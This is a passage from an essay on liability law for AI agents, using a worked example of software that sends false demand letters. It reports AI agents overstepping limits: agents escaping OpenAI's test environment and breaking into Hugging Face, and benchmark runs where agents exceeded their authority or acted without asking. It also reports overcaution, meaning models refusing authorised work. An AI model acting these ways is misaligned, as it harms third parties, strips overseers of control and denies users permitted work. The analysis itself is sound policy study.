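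| Rule | What each letter costs the firm | Letters sent | Innocent people accused | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1, with no check | 50,000 | 5,000 | −$400,000 |
| Negligence | $4, with a check | 50,000 | 1,000 | +$250,000 |
| Strict liability | $8, with a check and damages | 25,000 | 500 | +$300,000 |

Under a negligence rule, the firm buys the check because it would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Once it has checked, it owes nothing for the errors that remain, so it also sends the letters that bring in $6 and cost society $8. Strict liability makes the firm pay for those remaining errors too, so it stops sending those letters.

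In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) proved the general result and illustrated it with motorists. Under negligence, a careful driver may go out on a whim, because the driver isn't liable for the remaining danger to pedestrians. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts consider whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the driver drove too much. Strict liability also encourages kinds of care that courts can't observe, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror, or whether the firm's owner really reads a letter before approving it.

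A common objection is that strict liability deters useful acts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". The rule is meant to deter the $6 letters, so a fall in the number of acts doesn't by itself show that it has failed. The objection is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people other than the one who is liable. If a free tool earns its maker $10, gives users $50 of benefit and causes $20 of harm, strict liability stops the maker from offering it, even though society would gain $40.

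American courts might not apply strict liability to AI agents. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) criticises courts for generally requiring an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Under that test, the case for strict liability weakens as more people use AI agents, although the number of acts matters most when use is widespread. After the break-in at Hugging Face, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) called for putting advanced AI in the legal category that brings strict liability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We should push for no fault liability for actions taken by* replied that negligence already suits that case because it would make OpenAI pay. That may be right if OpenAI was careless, but negligence would not limit how many tests a careful company runs.

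### Replacing an employee with software

Employers are generally liable for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. If a firm's paralegal carelessly accuses a shop owner, the firm may have to pay. If software makes the accusation instead, no employee is at fault. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break the law. The shop owner may therefore have to show that the firm itself was careless in how it chose, instructed or monitored the system. Replacing the paralegal with software could then reduce the firm's share of the cost, which would be a new moral hazard and not just a volume effect.

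Opinions differ on how much the law has to change to close this gap. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) criticises the widespread assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing rules. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), similarly argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. But agents' actions are often less visible than that. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's draft email, which the user reads before sending, with agents' long, branching chains of actions, which courts will struggle to follow.

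The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that would help the shop owner. Courts would let people recover economic and emotional losses when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. They would also let such a case go to a jury without further evidence that the defendant was careless. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose different rules for different harms. This seems sensible, since a false demand letter has little in common with a cyberattack.

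### California

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. Baker Botts, a law firm, reports that the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, the photograph firm couldn't escape liability by saying that the software had picked the shop owner on its own. The firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the software's maker was partly to blame.

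AB 316 leaves California's existing negligence rule in place and doesn't create strict liability. Under that rule, as a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care". AB 316 may have little effect if courts would have refused to let principals blame the machine anyway, but it should discourage principals who were relying on that excuse.

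On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew or should have known they could escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. AB 316 still allows defendants to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, but the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

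Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has decided whether these legal theories apply.

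In the decision rule, taking away profits reduces the gain from acting, while civil penalties can raise the principal's costs even if no victim sues. The penalties matter because Porcaro describes the data known to have been taken as fairly benign, so a suit by Hugging Face for its actual losses might cost OpenAI little compared with the harm a similar attack could do. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. This is an argument about the cost share, but the court will have to decide the case on narrower legal grounds.

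### The European Union

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make it easier to sue the makers of defective software. It defines software as a product, and its introductory text, reproduced by Lexaris, says this includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. An injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when required. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows a defect is likely, though the maker can try to disprove it.

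These rules probably wouldn't help the shop owner. They cover death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, but not a lawyer's bill for answering a false demand. Only individuals can claim, so the rules wouldn't compensate a company such as Hugging Face either. And software that sends reckless letters because its owner told it to may not count as defective.

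Making the vendor liable can still affect the user through the price. In Shavell's 1980 paper, taxi firms that have to pay for accidents raise their fares, so passengers take fewer rides. A vendor that charged per letter could likewise add the expected cost of harm to its price. A flat subscription, such as Rytr's $29 for unlimited text, would give the user no reason to send fewer letters.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June, so some will probably be late.

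### When the wrongdoer can't pay or escapes a lawsuit

Liability works poorly against a firm that has little money or that victims are unlikely to sue. In the example, 50,000 unchecked letters do $1 million of harm. If one victim in ten sues, the firm can expect claims of $100,000. If it owns only $60,000, it can lose at most that amount, which is 6% of the harm. Checking every letter would cost $150,000, so even strict liability gives the firm no reason to do it.

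*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) treats both problems, injurers who can't pay and injurers who are hard to identify, as reasons to consider regulation. Regulation can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, as the market access rule for brokers does. The two problems need different solutions because they can affect different firms. It may be hard to connect a large AI company to harm it could pay for, whereas a small firm that signs its letters may have no money even though it is easy to find.

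### Insurance

Insurance could make a poor firm pay in advance, but it could also remove a rich firm's reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the firm in the example expects to owe $100,000 for its 25,000 checked letters. If an insurer covers all claims for a flat $100,000, the firm pays the same premium however many letters it sends and whether or not it checks them. It then has an incentive to send all 50,000 letters unchecked.

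The insurer could instead charge $4 for each checked letter and $20 for each unchecked one. The firm would then have the same incentives as under strict liability, without the risk that one bad year would ruin it. To do this, the insurer needs reliable records of which letters the firm checked. Making the firm pay the first part of every claim would also preserve some of its reason to be careful.

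If the law required insurance, the firm that owned only $60,000 would have to pay a premium before sending anything. But insurers may not want to sell the cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional wording that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A rich firm with such an exclusion has to pay for its own mistakes, so it should take more care. For a firm with few assets, the exclusion mostly means its victims go unpaid. Abraham and Sharkey expect the availability of insurance to influence how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

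### Clear instructions and permission

Designers can make it harder to cause harm. They could require principals to give exact instructions instead of naming a goal, since exact rules produced much more honest reports in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments. Exact rules may also help the agent. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models given explicit rules about when to act followed them correctly at least 97% of the time. But a principal who has to write a rule for every situation loses much of the benefit of an agent, and can still write a dishonest rule.

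The agent could also ask permission before doing anything serious. Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash is easy to undo, but permanently deleting it is not. Three computer science students judged what the agent should do in each case.

Depending on the model, agents went ahead in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have stopped, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have gone ahead. The students often disagreed with one another, so these aren't exact error rates. More worryingly, every model asked permission less often when it carried out the task than when it only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. The models' judgements barely changed when other people would see the result,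 which is a bad sign for third parties who might receive, for example, a letter sent by an agent.

Pochampally also cites a test called AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs and did so less often if they had asked first. Asking may not be the cause, because models that ask more may also be more careful in other ways. A software company can avoid relying on the model's judgement by building a separate program that blocks certain actions until the user approves them.

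Requiring approval restores some of the effort that automation removed. Reading 50,000 letters at two minutes each would take the owner almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. The owner might send fewer letters or click "approve" without reading them. Tesla drivers similarly learned to satisfy the system's warnings while remaining distracted. *DelegationBench* can't show how often owners would approve letters without reading them, because it used a scripted yes to answer every request for permission. Asking only about unusually large demands or weak matches would make careful reading more realistic. Even a careless click would leave a record that the owner had approved the letter.

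Requiring the owner's permission mainly restrains an agent that would otherwise exceed its instructions. An owner who wants to threaten innocent people will approve the threats.

### Records, fees and limits

Victims can't sue if they don't know whose agent harmed them. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If a major developer can lose track of its own agents, a shop owner has little chance of tracing an anonymous one. *How to Count AIs* proposes tying agents to identifiable people, but nobody has yet shown that this can deter anyone.

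Negligence law also gives a company a reason not to investigate the dangers of its agents, because the investigation may produce evidence that later shows the company was careless. Strict liability weakens that reason because the company has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger. The EU's disclosure rule may help too, but it applies to evidence the defendant has, so a company might respond by keeping fewer records. Legislators could require companies to keep records, although detailed logs would contain private information about the people the agents deal with.

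A fee makes each act more expensive without requiring anyone to prove harm. But a fee alone may reduce neither the number of acts nor the harm. If the firm in the example faced no liability and paid a fee of $4 a letter, an unchecked letter would cost it $5, and it would still send all 50,000 letters and accuse 5,000 innocent people. Adding a negligence rule would make the firm check its letters. The fee would raise the cost of each checked letter to $8, so the firm would send only 25,000, the same result as under strict liability.

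Finding the right fee would be difficult. The $405 federal filing fee hasn't prevented the surge in lawsuits by people without lawyers. A much higher fee might stop more weak claims, but it would also keep out poor people with strong ones. Fee waivers protect them, but a fee doesn't deter anyone who is excused from paying it. A fee that started only after the first 50 letters or claims would exempt most individuals and charge mass senders. It would also give mass senders a reason to spread their letters across many names, so senders would have to be reliably identified.

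Rate limits have the same weakness. A limit is simpler than a fee, and arXiv's cap on papers shows that an organisation can introduce one quickly, but someone with many good papers or valid claims can't pay to exceed it. Fees and limits designed for AI agents are still mostly proposals, and one month of figures from arXiv isn't enough to judge how well a cap works.

### Agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose Law-Following AI, meaning agents that refuse illegal orders. LawAI points out that the law would have to change first, since agents can't follow laws that don't apply to them. It proposes giving agents legal duties without treating them as persons. Developers can already train models to refuse, and some newer models reliably turn down serious wrongdoing, but the guardrails that Köbis and colleagues tested often failed to stop small lies.

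Refusals also block lawful work. Pochampally cites one benchmark in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. In another, where models judged proposed actions, they wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

If most users are honest, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block more lawful work than crime. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are illegal, and an agent refuses 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. It stops 90 illegal acts and 495 lawful ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the illegal acts are cyberattacks, but probably not if they are exaggerated product reviews. Honest users who get a mistaken refusal can usually rephrase the request or do the work themselves, though this takes time. Dishonest users can do the same, or switch to a model that doesn't refuse.
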